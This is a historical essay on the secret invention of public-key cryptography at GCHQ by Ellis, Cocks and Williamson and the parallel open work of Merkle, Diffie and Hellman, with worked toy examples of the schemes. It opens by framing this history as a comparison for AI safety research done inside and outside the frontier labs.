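# Secret and open cryptography research in the 1970s and 1980s, and what it suggests about AI safety research inside and outside the labs

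## Cryptography around 1970 and the two communities that came to share it

Public-key cryptography enciphers messages with a key that can be made public, because nobody can feasibly use it to work out the key that deciphers them. It protects card payments on the internet, among other things. Three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented it in secret between 1970 and 1976. Researchers in California and Massachusetts, who knew nothing of the British work, reached the same mathematics between 1974 and 1977 and published it. The British inventors could not say publicly that they had been first until 1997, when GCHQ released their papers.

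James Ellis, one of the three, wrote an account of the work, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, in which he says that professional cryptographers normally work in "closed communities". A closed community here means researchers whose results only cleared colleagues may read. In cryptography these were the staff of GCHQ, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and their contractors. The open community, which barely existed around 1970, consists of researchers who publish and whose work anyone may check. In cryptography these came to be mostly people at universities and companies.

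AI research now has a similar division. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, detect when they do not, and limit the harm. Frontier labs do some of this research and publish part of it, while people elsewhere work on the same problems without access to what the labs hold back. An outsider who finds no paper on a method cannot tell whether nobody has thought of it or a lab has had it for years. In cryptography, the secret side eventually released some of its files, so it is possible to compare dates and see how far ahead the insiders were and what their secrecy achieved. How much of this applies to AI is an open question.

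### Ciphers, keys and the trouble with couriers

A cipher is a procedure for making a message unreadable and then readable again. How it changes the message depends on a key, a secret number that sender and receiver both hold. *Privacy on the Line* (Diffie and Landau, 2007) is a history of the politics of encryption co-written by Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors on the open side. It gives an example that can be done by hand. The sender writes the message as digits, writes the key underneath, and adds each column without carrying. The year 1999 under the key 6425 becomes 7314. The receiver subtracts 6425 without borrowing and gets 1999 back. An eavesdropper who sees 7314 learns nothing about the year, because the key 5314 would have produced the same digits from 2000, and every other year also has a key that would have produced them.

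This protection is absolute if the key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. Soviet diplomats relied on the system from the late 1920s. In early 1942 the people who made their key sheets produced four copies of some instead of two, and American and British analysts spent decades exploiting the repeated keys.

Most ciphers use a short key. A machine or, by 1970, an electronic circuit mixes the key with the message in such a complicated way that a small secret can protect a great deal of traffic. But a short key also makes it possible, at least in principle, for someone without the key to recover the message, which is called codebreaking or cryptanalysis. Even a huge number of possible keys does not prevent this. A cipher that always replaces each letter with the same other letter has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, far too many to try one by one. *Privacy and Authentication* (Diffie and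 Hellman, 1979) points out that a skilled analyst can still break almost any English message of 25 letters or more in such a cipher. The substitution preserves letter frequencies, so the symbol that stands for E still tends to be the most common.

Since the 1880s cryptographers have generally assumed that the enemy knows the cipher and lacks only the key. Diffie and Hellman justify this assumption on engineering grounds, arguing that security should not depend on a secret that is hard to change once it leaks. Replacing a key takes only a new number, whereas replacing a cipher means new equipment at every station.

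So the key carries all the weight, and both parties need it before they can exchange a word. Armed forces sent keys by courier. Businesses might have used registered mail, wrote Hellman, in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002), a 1978 article reprinted with a new introduction, but either way the process was slow and expensive. It also scales badly. In a network of n users, each can pair up with n − 1 others, and counting this way counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair needs a separate key, then:

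- 100 users need 4,950 keys;
- 1,000 users need 499,500;
- a million users need almost 500 billion.

Organisations had ways around this, but each had a drawback. The US Navy's broadcast to its ships used one key for the whole fleet, changed daily, so when a chief petty officer named Jerry Whitworth sold keys to Soviet intelligence, he exposed much more than one ship's messages. The alternative was a central office that shared one long-term key with each user and generated a new key whenever two of them wanted to talk. A thousand users then need only a thousand long-term keys, but the office can read everything. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, recalled objecting to such offices because a burglary or a subpoena could compromise every user at once.

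Ellis wrote that in the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage vast quantities of key material, and that it seemed obvious to everyone, himself included, that there was no alternative. They reasoned that if the receiver knew nothing the interceptor didn't, the interceptor could read any message the receiver could. Since an alternative seemed impossible, nobody had an incentive to look for one.

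### Calculations that are hard to undo

The answer that both communities found rests on one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to do and infeasible to reverse. Computer engineers were already using them to protect passwords, an idea that Diffie credits to Roger Needham of Cambridge. The computer stores the result of a one-way calculation on each password instead of the password itself. When a user logs in, it repeats the calculation on what they type and compares the results. A thief who copies the stored results cannot work back from them to anything the computer would accept.

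Multiplication is the most familiar candidate. Hellman asks the reader to factor 518,940,557 by hand, and then to multiply 15,107 by 34,351. The multiplication takes a minute or two and shows that these two numbers are the factors. With factors of a hundred digits each, a computer of 1978 could do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but no known method could recover the factors in any useful time.

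"Infeasible" here means that no known method would work in practice. Nobody had proved that such a method could not exist. Diffie and Hellman said in 1979 that the theory of computation could not show that any codebreaking problem was truly out of reach, so cryptographers had to test a system by letting capable people attack it. By 2002, Hellman reported that better methods had considerably reduced the effort needed for factoring.

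A one-way function alone cannot be used to send messages, because the receiver could not reverse it either. A trapdoor function is easy to reverse for anyone who has a certain piece of secret information. Someone who holds the secret can publish the forward calculation, and any stranger can then use it to encrypt a message that only the holder can recover, without a courier having to deliver a key first. Hellman compares this to a strongbox with one combination that locks it and another that unlocks it, where the owner gives out only the locking combination.

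The functions that both communities settled on use the arithmetic of remainders. Choose a whole number, called the modulus, and after every step keep only the remainder from dividing by it. With modulus 7, for example, 5 × 4 = 20 leaves 6, and mathematicians write 20 mod 7 = 6. Powers behave oddly under this rule. The successive powers of 3, with modulus 7, are

3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1

and then the list repeats. Ordinary powers climb steadily, so a person trying to work out which power of 3 gives some large number can tell whether a guess was too high or too low. The remainders jump about and offer no such hint.

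This hardly matters with a modulus of 7, because the whole list fits on one line, but it matters a great deal with a prime modulus of about 1,000 binary digits (some 300 decimal digits). Computing a power is still quick with repeated squaring. For example, a³⁷ can be computed by squaring a five times, which gives a², a⁴, a⁸, a¹⁶ and a³², and then multiplying a³², a⁴ and a together. This takes seven multiplications instead of 36. For the larger modulus, repeated squaring needs about 2,000. Finding the exponent from the result is called the discrete logarithm problem, and Diffie estimated in 1988 that solving it for a modulus of this size took more than 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) operations.

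The list above ended in 1, which is an instance of Fermat's little theorem. If p is a prime and a is not a multiple of p, then aᵖ⁻¹ mod p = 1. (Here 3⁶ = 729 = 7 × 104 + 1.) Adding p − 1 to an exponent therefore leaves the remainder mod p unchanged, which gives a way to undo one power by taking another. For example, let p = 11 and let the message be 2. Cubing the message gives 8. Raising 8 to the seventh power brings back the message, because 3 × 7 = 21 is 1 more than a multiple of p − 1 = 10. In full, 8⁷ = 2²¹ = 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ × 2, and each 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11, so the result is 2.

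Anyone who knows the 11 and the 3 can find the 7, so there is no trapdoor yet. If the modulus is instead the product of two large primes p and q, the number (p − 1)(q − 1) takes the place of p − 1, and computing it from the product alone is as hard as factoring the product. Whoever chose the primes can work out the undoing exponent, while others have no practical way to find it.

### Two agencies, and two jobs that conflict

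GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, intercepts and reads foreign communications for the British government. Its communications security arm, the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), protected the government's own communications. The secret work on public-key cryptography began at CESG as an attempt to help the armed forces with their keys.

The American counterpart is NSA, which President Truman created by a secret order in 1952. It too had the double task of reading foreign traffic and protecting American traffic. Combining the two makes sense because people who break ciphers know best what makes a cipher weak. But the tasks can conflict. If American banks can buy a strong cipher, foreign governments can get it too, and NSA can then read less of their traffic. Kahn (1979), in *Cryptology Goes Public*, asked whether a government should advise its own citizens on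 protecting their messages when the same advice might help other countries keep it from reading theirs. The two halves of NSA seem to have fought over this question when the US government chose a cipher for civilian use in the 1970s.

NSA usually avoided the choice by keeping cryptography inside the agency. According to Diffie and Landau, it classified all its cipher designs as secret and closed to foreigners, and from its creation it tried, with remarkable success, to control all cryptographic work in the United States.

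### What an outsider could read

Diffie (1996), in his *Foreword* to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, writes that until the First World War important developments in cryptography appeared in print more or less as they would in any other technical field. As late as 1918, William Friedman, who later became the leading American codebreaker, could publish one of the century's most influential papers on codebreaking as a report of a private laboratory, although it came out of war work. At about the same time, Edward Hebern, an inventor in California, patented a cipher machine built on rotating wired wheels.

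The history of Hebern's machine shows how the exchange of ideas between government and outside cryptographers changed. Friedman broke the machine in 1921, and the US Army fixed its weaknesses without telling Hebern how. The Army then used his invention without paying him, and his heirs recovered part of the money only in the 1950s. Friedman's 1925 paper on the machine was still secret when Diffie and Landau wrote in 2007.

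By the end of the Second World War the public literature on cryptography had died, in Diffie's phrase, except for a 1949 paper on the mathematics of secrecy by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The paper grew out of war work, and Diffie suspects that the authorities declassified it by mistake. He calls the years from 1949 to 1967 barren, which is a slight exaggeration, since a few papers did appear whose relevance to cryptography was not obvious at first.

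One group also worked on cryptography inside the US government but outside NSA. Horst Feistel, a German immigrant, built it up in the 1950s at an Air Force research centre in Massachusetts, where it designed the first practical ciphers of the type that later became the American civilian standard. Diffie and Landau believe that NSA eventually got the work shut down. Feistel tried again in the mid-1960s at the Mitre Corporation, a defence contractor, but gave up under what people there took to be pressure from NSA. He eventually joined IBM, which had banking customers and let him publish.

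In 1967 the journalist David Kahn published *The Codebreakers*, a roughly thousand-page history of secret writing, despite NSA's efforts to prevent it. The book contained no new technical ideas, and Diffie and Hellman, who admired it, warned that it left much to be desired as a technical reference. But Kahn explained how the older machines worked, mentioned things the government still considered secret, and argued that codebreaking had changed the course of wars. The book sold well enough to get tens of thousands of people thinking about cryptography for the first time, and a few new papers followed.

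Little cryptography research was done in the open around 1970. Kahn described the cryptologists outside NSA, before computers spread, as a few hundred hobbyists who solved pencil-and-paper puzzles, though this leaves out Feistel. When Diffie entered the field in late 1972, he found some classic papers and some obscure technical reports, including IBM's, but no modern textbook. Around the same time, colleagues told Martin Hellman, at Stanford, that he was crazy to take up the subject. They said NSA had spent enormous sums on it for decades, so he was unlikely to find anything new, and the government would classify anything good he did find. Hellman later thought their advice was wiser than he had been willing to admit at the time.

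Diffie describes an obstacle besides official secrecy, one that would have existed even in a completely open field. It is easy to invent a cipher that looks unbreakable and much harder to find the flaw in someone else's, especially when the design is messy. Academics had no real messages to protect or opponents to fear, so they had little way of showing that one design was cleverer than another, and the competition that drives most research never started.

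### Ellis's argument for saying nothing

Ellis explains well why the closed community kept its work secret. Scientists try to publish first, he writes, because a scientific result gains its value by spreading. Cryptography is unusual because it is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little as possible. Cryptographers compromise by working in a closed community that is large enough for colleagues to maintain each other's standards but keeps its work secret from everyone else. They normally disclose work only for the sake of historical accuracy, and only after somebody has clearly shown that continued secrecy has no further benefit, so anyone who wants to publish bears the whole burden of proof. Ellis even uses the verb "published" for an internal CESG report that only cleared readers could see.

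The argument is strong for codebreaking. In 1927 the British government revealed that it had been reading Soviet messages, after Parliament pressed it to justify a raid on a Soviet trade office in London. The Soviets changed their diplomatic codes two weeks later, and according to R. V. Jones, Britain's wartime head of scientific intelligence, the new codes were still unreadable in 1946. Disclosure leads to new codes less reliably than the agencies tend to assume. Kahn notes that Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it, and that several countries did nothing after two NSA defectors named them in 1960 as countries whose codes had been broken. Still, an agency cannot know in advance whether an opponent will change its codes.

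Diffie and Landau separate codemaking from spying, which Ellis's argument treats as one. Spying is essentially impossible without secrecy, but a cipher needs only a secret key, and its design can be as well known as the make of a door lock. Keeping the design secret may help, but they think the drawbacks usually outweigh the benefit. One drawback is that fewer people get to look for mistakes. They think the whole subject, including parts with no great need for secrecy, became more secret between the 1920s and the 1960s because single organisations came to do both jobs.

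Public-key cryptography is an extreme case of codemaking, because it is meant to stay secure even when an interceptor knows everything about the scheme except one private key. Publishing it would not have exposed any British messages. GCHQ's remaining reason for secrecy was that other people, including those whose messages it wanted to read, might have used it too.

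## GCHQ's secret discovery, 1969 to 1976

James Ellis joined CESG, GCHQ's communications security arm, in 1965. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh quotes a colleague, Richard Walton, who remembered Ellis as a quirky worker who never really fitted into the daily business there. "You had to sort through some rubbish sometimes," Walton said, but Ellis was exceptional at producing new ideas. People took their impossible problems to him, and in the late 1960s the most pressing was managing keys. The armed forces were giving cipher equipment to lower and lower levels of command, and somebody had to deliver, guard and eventually destroy the keys for every extra device. Clifford Cocks, who later found the first practical solution, says in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024) that Ellis was looking for a way to cut the rising cost of managing keys.

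### Noise on a telephone line

Ellis found his clue in a wartime American report, Bell Telephone Laboratories' *Final Report on Project C-43* (1944). The report is mostly about breaking speech scramblers, the devices that disguised radiotelephone conversations. It also catalogues scrambling methods, some purely speculative, and a few of these mask the speaker's voice with noise.

Noise can mask a telephone call, but the difficulty is removing it at the other end. The Next Wave (2008) describes a patent that R. D. Parker filed in 1919 for masking a call with a signal from a phonograph record. The receiver subtracted the signal using a synchronised copy of the record, which was in effect a key that both ends needed. The Bell engineers considered sending the noise down a second wire instead, but an enemy who tapped both wires could then subtract it too.

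In the version that interested Ellis, the receiver feeds random noise into the line while the sender talks. If the speech signal at some instant is 3 units and the noise is 40, the line carries 43. The receiver produced the 40, so he can subtract it and get 3, but someone tapping the line has only the 43. The Bell engineers saw that this would fail on radio, because the noise weakens with distance from the receiving station and an interceptor near the sender would hear the speech clearly. On a telephone line, they could keep this weakening small. According to Ellis, the scheme had such obvious practical disadvantages that nobody used it.

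Ellis didn't need the noisy-line scheme to be practical, only to show that the accepted argument was wrong. That argument held that the receiver must know something the interceptor doesn't, and that the sender must know it too, since otherwise it could play no part in the message. On the noisy line, the receiver's secret is the noise, but the sender never learns it and nobody has to deliver it beforehand.

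Ellis imagined giving the interceptor an identical receiving set, connected at the same point on the line, so that the receiver had no advantage in equipment or position. The interceptor still couldn't understand the speech, because he didn't make the noise that covers it. If he added noise of his own, he would only spoil the message for the real receiver and give himself away. Ellis concluded that the old rule was correct for a receiver who merely listens, but a receiver who takes part in the encipherment can make up a secret on the spot.

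### Ellis's three tables

With digital messages, the receiver can take part in the encryption only by sending digits to the sender, and an interceptor will see those digits. Ellis was in bed one night when he wondered whether this could ever keep a message secure, and within a few minutes he had proved that in theory it could. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970), a CESG report marked secret, sets out the proof.

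Ellis began by ignoring how cipher machines work inside. A large enough table of inputs and outputs can do the work of any machine that always gives the same output for the same input. Conversely, any table that can be described without contradiction corresponds to a machine that is at least logically possible. So Ellis only had to describe suitable tables.

The scheme uses three tables, M1, M2 and M3, and the interceptor may have copies of all three. The receiver picks a random number k, looks it up in M1, and sends the entry, x, to the sender. M2 has a column for every possible x and a row for every possible message. The sender looks up column x and the row for the message p, and sends back the entry, z. The receiver then looks up k and z in M3 and finds p.

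A toy version uses only the numbers 1 to 4. Suppose the third entry of M1 is 4, and column 4 of M2 is 1, 3, 4, 2.

1. The receiver picks k = 3 and sends x = 4.
2. The sender's message is 2, so he takes the second entry of column 4 and sends z = 3.
3. Column 3 of M3 reads 1, 4, 2, 3, which are the positions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in column 4 of M2. The receiver takes the third entry and gets 2.

The interceptor has seen the 4 and the 3. He can go down column 4 of M2 until he finds the 3, or search M1 for the 4 to learn k and then use M3 himself. With four entries, either search takes seconds. Ellis put the entries in random order, so that no method is quicker than searching, and made the tables enormous. A message of 100 binary digits, about 20 letters, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so the interceptor has to search a column with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, while the receiver does one look-up.

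Ellis himself raised the objection that if 2¹⁰⁰ searches are too many for the interceptor, the legitimate users can't have a table with 2²⁰⁰ entries. He answered that he wasn't proposing to build one. The tables showed that the requirements were consistent with each other. An enormous number of functions would satisfy them, and only one set had to be simple enough for a real machine to compute. The proof also made it harder to show that the search for such a set was hopeless. The only apparent fault of the tables was their size and cost, so any theorem that ruled out the whole idea would have to be about those.

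Non-secret encryption, as Ellis called it, could never give the absolute protection of a random key as long as the message. Anyone who has the openly sent key can encipher a guess and compare the result with the intercepted ciphertext, so an interceptor who tries every possible message is bound to succeed. Ellis warned that users would have to pad standard phrases with random material to stop an interceptor from guessing the whole message.

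Ellis had no difficulty with M1, since any good key generator of the time would do, and M2 was not difficult on its own. The unsolved problem was finding an M3 that a machine could compute. Undoing M2 had to be easy for someone who knew k and infeasible for someone who knew only x, even though x depends entirely on k. Ellis suggested two approaches. One was to build M2 around any irreversible M1, which would have been very convenient but might be impossible. The other was to find particular functions for which undoing M2 required the inverse of M1, later called a trapdoor. Attempts along these lines had failed but had seemed "tantalisingly near to success at times".

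### A newcomer's evening

*The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) summarises the 1969 comments of GCHQ's chief mathematician, who was impressed by Ellis's ingenuity and saw no objection in principle, but couldn't think of a way to implement the scheme or take advantage of it. Mathematicians and engineers made several studies between 1970 and 1973 and got no useful results. Ellis left the search to others because his number theory was weak. He also worried that they might all be trying to break "some subtle law of mathematics".

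Others at GCHQ doubted the idea itself. Ralph Benjamin, the former GCHQ director of science and technology who assessed the proposal, describes a "dogma" that encryption and decryption were equal and opposite, which nobody had challenged for centuries (*Secret coding inventors finally win recognition*, CIOL). Cocks remembers that some colleagues called Ellis's idea "crazy" and assumed there must be a reason it couldn't work (*In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, an interview in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust).

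Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973, aged 22, after a Cambridge degree and an unfinished doctorate in number theory at Oxford. About six weeks later, his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about a "really cool problem" that nobody had got far with. Cocks had little to do that evening and solved it at home.

Cocks is modest about solving the problem and gives several reasons for his luck. Patterson had described it to him in purely mathematical terms, so he knew that he needed a one-way function. Having just come from number theory, he thought of factoring straight away. He also hadn't realised how many people had already tried and failed. Ellis had ended his report by hoping that it would stimulate "those proficient in these matters", but only people with clearance could read it, and the one who solved the problem was a number theorist whom GCHQ had hired for other reasons. Publication would have shown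 the problem to many more people like him, but no one knows whether any of them would have solved it before November 1973.

### Cocks's scheme

Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November, sets out the solution in about a page:

1. The receiver picks two large primes, P and Q, where P does not divide Q − 1 and Q does not divide P − 1. He sends their product, N = PQ.
2. The sender turns the message into a number C smaller than N, computes D = Cᴺ mod N, and sends D.
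3. The receiver finds a number P′ for which P × P′ leaves remainder 1 on division by Q − 1, and a number Q′ for which Q × Q′ leaves remainder 1 on division by P − 1. Raising D to the power P′ gives C mod Q, and raising D to the power Q′ gives C mod P. Together these two remainders determine C.

For example, let P = 7 and Q = 11, so that N = 77, and let the message be 2. The sender needs 2⁷⁷ mod 77. Repeated squaring, with a reduction mod 77 at each step, gives

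2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16, 2⁸ = 25, 2¹⁶ = 9, 2³² = 4, 2⁶⁴ = 16.

Since 77 = 64 + 8 + 4 + 1, the sender multiplies 16 × 25 × 16 × 2, divides by 77 and sends the remainder, 18.

The receiver needs P′ and Q′. He can use P′ = 3, because P × P′ = 21 is 1 more than a multiple of 10, and Q′ = 5, because Q × Q′ = 55 is 1 more than a multiple of 6. For large primes he would find them with Euclid's algorithm, which is ancient and very fast. He then computes 18³ mod 11 = 2 and 18⁵ mod 7 = 2. The message is 2, the only number from 0 to 76 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by either 11 or 7. The two remainders usually differ. A message of 30, for example, would give 8 and 2, but only one number from 0 to 76 fits any given pair.

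Fermat's little theorem explains why this works. It implies that the eleventh power of a number has the same remainder mod 11 as the number itself. The sender raised 2 to the power 77, which is the same as raising 2⁷ to the power 11, so 18 has the same remainder mod 11 as 2⁷. Cubing 18 therefore gives the same remainder as 2²¹, which by Fermat's theorem is the same as that of 2, because 21 is 1 more than a multiple of 10. Similarly, 18 has the same remainder mod 7 as 2¹¹, and its fifth power has the same remainder as 2⁵⁵, which is again that of 2 because 55 is 1 more than a multiple of 6. For any other primes, the receiver chooses P′ and Q′ so that these powers also give the remainders of the original message.

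An interceptor has seen 77 and 18. If he can split 77 into 7 and 11, he can find 3 and 5 as the receiver did and read the message. Cocks estimated that the users' work grows roughly as the square or cube of the number of digits in N, while factoring N takes about N^(1/4) steps. By these estimates, for an N of a hundred decimal digits, the users need at most tens of millions of steps and the interceptor needs about 10²⁵. Recovering C without factoring N would take longer, on the order of N steps. Cocks did not prove that faster methods were impossible, and researchers later found some.

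The receiver can use the same N for many messages. With an ordinary cipher, an enemy who guesses part of a message gains a matching pair of plain and enciphered text to work from. Cocks pointed out that such a pair gives the enemy nothing new in his system, because the enemy already knows how to encipher and can make as many pairs as he likes.

The scheme follows the second of Ellis's two suggestions. His k is the pair of primes, x is their product, and M1 is multiplication, which Ellis found "startlingly simple". M2 raises the message to the N-th power, and M3 is the receiver's calculation with P′ and Q′. RSA, which three researchers at MIT published in 1977, is the same method except that the receiver can choose the sender's exponent, which is always N in the earlier scheme.

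### Williamson's two schemes

A couple of months later, Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, brought Ellis a different method. Ellis had already wondered about using two ciphers that commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. The idea can be illustrated with a box that takes two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it. The receiver adds a second padlock and posts it back. The sender removes the first padlock and posts the box again. The receiver can then remove the second padlock and open the box, which has been locked each time it was in the post, without either person having sent a key.

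Most ciphers do not commute, but taking powers does, because raising a number to the power k and then to the power l gives the same result as using l first and then k. Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, described the method using shift registers, circuits found in many cipher machines of the time. Ellis later restated it in the arithmetic of remainders. A large prime is public. The sender has a message M and a secret exponent k, and the receiver has a secret exponent l. Each also calculates a second exponent, K or L, that undoes the first.

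With 23 as the prime, two exponents undo each other when their product is 1 more than a multiple of 22. The sender takes k = 3 and K = 15, and the receiver takes l = 5 and L = 9. Both products are 45. The message is 2.

1. The sender computes 2³ mod 23 and sends 8.
2. The receiver computes 8⁵ mod 23 and returns 16.
3. The sender computes 16¹⁵ mod 23, which removes the cubing, and sends 9.
4. The receiver computes 9⁹ mod 23 and gets 2.

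The interceptor knows Mᵏ, Mᵏˡ and Mˡ and wants to find M. Williamson showed that the interceptor can do this by solving what GCHQ called the distance problem for shift registers, which corresponds to the discrete logarithm problem for remainders. He also wanted to prove the converse, that anyone who could read the messages could solve the distance problem, because then the scheme would be exactly as secure as a problem people had already studied. He couldn't, so there might have been an easier way to read the messages. The method was also wasteful, because it needed three bits of transmission for every bit of message, against two in Cocks's scheme.

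Williamson's second idea is much neater. Cocks dates it to the autumn of 1974, but Williamson (1976) did not write it up until 10 August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*. It starts from the fact that two people who want to use an ordinary cipher can use any secret number as long as they both end up with the same one, so neither has to send the other a particular number.

Both parties and the interceptor know a modulus and a base x. One party picks a secret random exponent a and sends xᵃ, while the other picks b and sends xᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret exponent. The first gets (xᵇ)ᵃ and the second gets (xᵃ)ᵇ, both of which equal xᵃᵇ. They use this number as their key.

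Suppose the modulus is 23, the base is 5, and the two parties' secrets are 6 and 15. Dividing 5² = 25 by 23 leaves 2, so 5⁶ = (5²)³ leaves the same remainder as 2³, which is 8. Similarly, 5¹⁵ = (5²)⁷ × 5 leaves the same remainder as 2⁷ × 5 = 640, which is 19. The first party sends 8 and the second sends 19. The first then computes 19⁶ mod 23, the second computes 8¹⁵ mod 23, and both get 2.

The interceptor has 23, 5, 8 and 19. Multiplying 8 by 19 doesn't help him, because that adds the exponents instead of multiplying them and gives 5²¹, which leaves a remainder of 14. The obvious method is to find which power of 5 leaves 8 or 19. This is the discrete logarithm problem again, which is easy here but infeasible with a large enough modulus.

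This method takes one fewer transmission than the three-pass scheme and doesn't require finding exponents that undo each other. Ellis called it the sort of idea that is obvious once somebody else has thought of it. His colleagues at GCHQ credited him with it because he often explained it to them, but he later insisted that the credit belonged to Williamson. Diffie and Hellman published the same method in November 1976, three months after Williamson's note.

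### Why GCHQ did not build it

CESG studied how to put the schemes into practice and, according to Cocks, preferred Williamson's for engineering reasons. Cocks told Chalkdust that GCHQ shared his idea with its intelligence allies, but he did not name them in the interview. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier wrote that outsiders still did not know whether NSA had developed public-key cryptography itself before learning of it from others. People at GCHQ debated whether to take out a patent, but they built no working system at the time.

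Cocks thinks the cost was decisive. Computers of the 1970s were so slow that public-key encryption would have needed special-purpose equipment, and even that would have been very slow. Ellis had started the research to save money, so a system that cost more than couriers was no use. Cocks still thinks the decision not to use it was correct.

Williamson's 1976 note includes the arithmetic behind one such estimate. He assumed numbers of about 1,600 bits. Each party calculates two powers, each of which takes about 1,600 squarings and up to 1,600 further multiplications. Multiplying two such numbers takes about 2,000 elementary steps, for a total of about 13 million. At 25 microseconds a step, a figure he called guesswork, a minicomputer would need about five minutes.

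The result is 1,600 bits of key. If the users added the key to the message, as Williamson suggested, it would cover only about 320 letters. It would go much further if they used it to set an ordinary cipher for a day's traffic, and five minutes a day sounds tolerable. Williamson wrote that GCHQ could implement non-secret encryption with current technology, and that special hardware would easily reach telegraph speeds. This seems to conflict with the later explanation that the technology was not ready. But he was asking whether a machine could do the calculation at all, while CESG had to consider the cost of equipping a whole network. Cocks dates the first experimental hardware outside GCHQ to about 1980 and the first commercial products to about 1985, which suggests that CESG's caution was reasonable.

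Another worry was authentication, or how each party could know who was at the other end. An interceptor who can replace messages as well as read them can carry out a separate key exchange with each party, posing to each as the other. He then has both keys and can read every message before passing it on. Ellis had touched on this in 1970, when he wrote that an interceptor could take an active part only by posing as the receiver and keeping the real one out.

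Schneier has a less flattering explanation. He thinks that people trying to secure a military did not consider the problems of business and personal communication, so the British did not see their invention as a solution to key management or think of digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce for a message and that anyone can check. Schneier is wrong about key management, which was the reason for the work. Ellis's 1970 report mentions setting keys remotely as "one very profitable use". Schneier has a better case on signatures, since none of the four reports that Ellis, Cocks and Williamson wrote between 1970 and 1976 mentions them.

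Besides the engineering concerns, Williamson hesitated because he had come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption since describing his first scheme. He admitted in the 1976 note that this put him in "an embarrassing position". He had no proof that breaking the encryption required any guaranteed amount of work. He recognised that nobody had such a proof for ordinary ciphers either, but he was still worried, and he asked readers to put "if the method is sound then" in front of everything that followed. He also described how two parties could get more bits of key than they transmitted, by combining several secret numbers on each side. He felt that this must have a flaw but could not find one, and said he would be grateful if anyone else could, though only cleared colleagues were able to try.

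Williamson knew where to look for the missing theory. Mathematicians outside GCHQ were publishing work on the smallest number of steps a computer needs to calculate a given function, and he saw that this bore directly on the problem. His references include a paper by Volker Strassen, published in a journal that June, and a book still in press. He wrote that he regretted lacking the background to understand the paper, and that he probably wouldn't understand the book either.

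## The open discovery, 1974 to 1978

In the autumn of 1974, at about the time Williamson thought of his second scheme, Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, set himself a version of Ellis's problem. He was taking a course on computer security and had no background in cryptography. He imagined an intruder who had learned everything stored in a computer and in a user's terminal. The owners then shut the intruder out, but he could still listen to the line between the two machines. Merkle asked whether the user and the computer could communicate privately again without a courier.

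In *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)*, a collection of his early drafts with an interview, Merkle (2002) recalled trying to prove that they could not. He failed, and began to suspect that they could. If both machines behaved predictably, an intruder who knew their starting state could follow everything they did, so the machines would have to choose something at random. Within a few days he had a method. Ellis had also come to doubt an argument that everyone accepted, but only because of the noisy telephone line.

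### A million puzzles

Merkle described his first method in *Project Proposal* (1974), the paper he handed in for the course. The method was guessing, and he assured his teacher that he was not joking. Two sites pick keywords at random from 100 million possibilities, put each one through a one-way function and send each other the results. When the same result turns up on both sides, both sites know which keyword produced it. About 10,000 guesses each should be enough, because each of one site's guesses can match any of the other's, and 10,000 × 10,000 is 100 million. An enemy has to try all 100 million. At 1,000 guesses a second, the sites need roughly ten seconds and the enemy needs about a day.

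He soon found a tidier version, which Merkle (1978), in *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, set out in full. With a million puzzles, and with the two parties under their usual names of Alice and Bob, it works like this:

1. Alice makes a million puzzles. Each is a short message in a strong cipher, but she restricts herself to about a million of the cipher's keys, so anyone who tries them all can open it. Inside are a serial number, a long random key, and a fixed number that tells the solver he has opened the puzzle correctly.
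2. Alice sends Bob all the puzzles. He picks one at random and tries keys until it opens.
3. Bob sends back the serial number. Alice looks up the long key that goes with it, and they both use that key from then on.

An eavesdropper sees the serial number too, but the serial numbers are inside the puzzles, so he has to open one after another until he finds the right one. Alice and Bob each do about a million steps of work. Opening every puzzle would take the eavesdropper a million million steps, though on average he would need about a quarter of that. Diffie worked out the times for a machine that tries 10,000 keys a second. Sending the puzzles over a fast line and solving one would each take about a minute, but the eavesdropper would need 25 million seconds, or more than nine months.

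The eavesdropper's work grows only as the square of Alice and Bob's. To make him do 10³⁰ steps, roughly what Diffie estimated for breaking the later key exchange with a large modulus, Alice and Bob would each have to do 10¹⁵ steps. At 10,000 steps a second, that would take them more than 3,000 years. Merkle knew that he needed a method in which the eavesdropper's work grew exponentially, and he saw no reason why one shouldn't exist.

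The course proposal also contains a "Method 2", in which one site would turn an ordinary cipher, in many small steps, into an equivalent one that looked impossible to reverse. The site would send out the scrambled version for others to encrypt with and keep the original for decrypting. This is public-key encryption in outline, though Merkle wasn't sure it would work and couldn't show that it was secure. He also saw the authentication problem that worried CESG, in which an enemy poses to each site as the other.

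### Merkle's teacher and referees

The second project in Merkle's proposal was about data compression. He admitted that he was "not entirely thrilled" by it, but Lance Hoffman, who taught the course, preferred it. Merkle rewrote his proposal for the first project more simply, Hoffman still showed little interest, and Merkle dropped the course. In *Public-Key Cryptography*, Merkle recalls that Bob Fabry, another Berkeley faculty member, saw at once that the idea was new and told him to publish it and "win fame and fortune". In August 1975 Merkle sent it to *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science journal.

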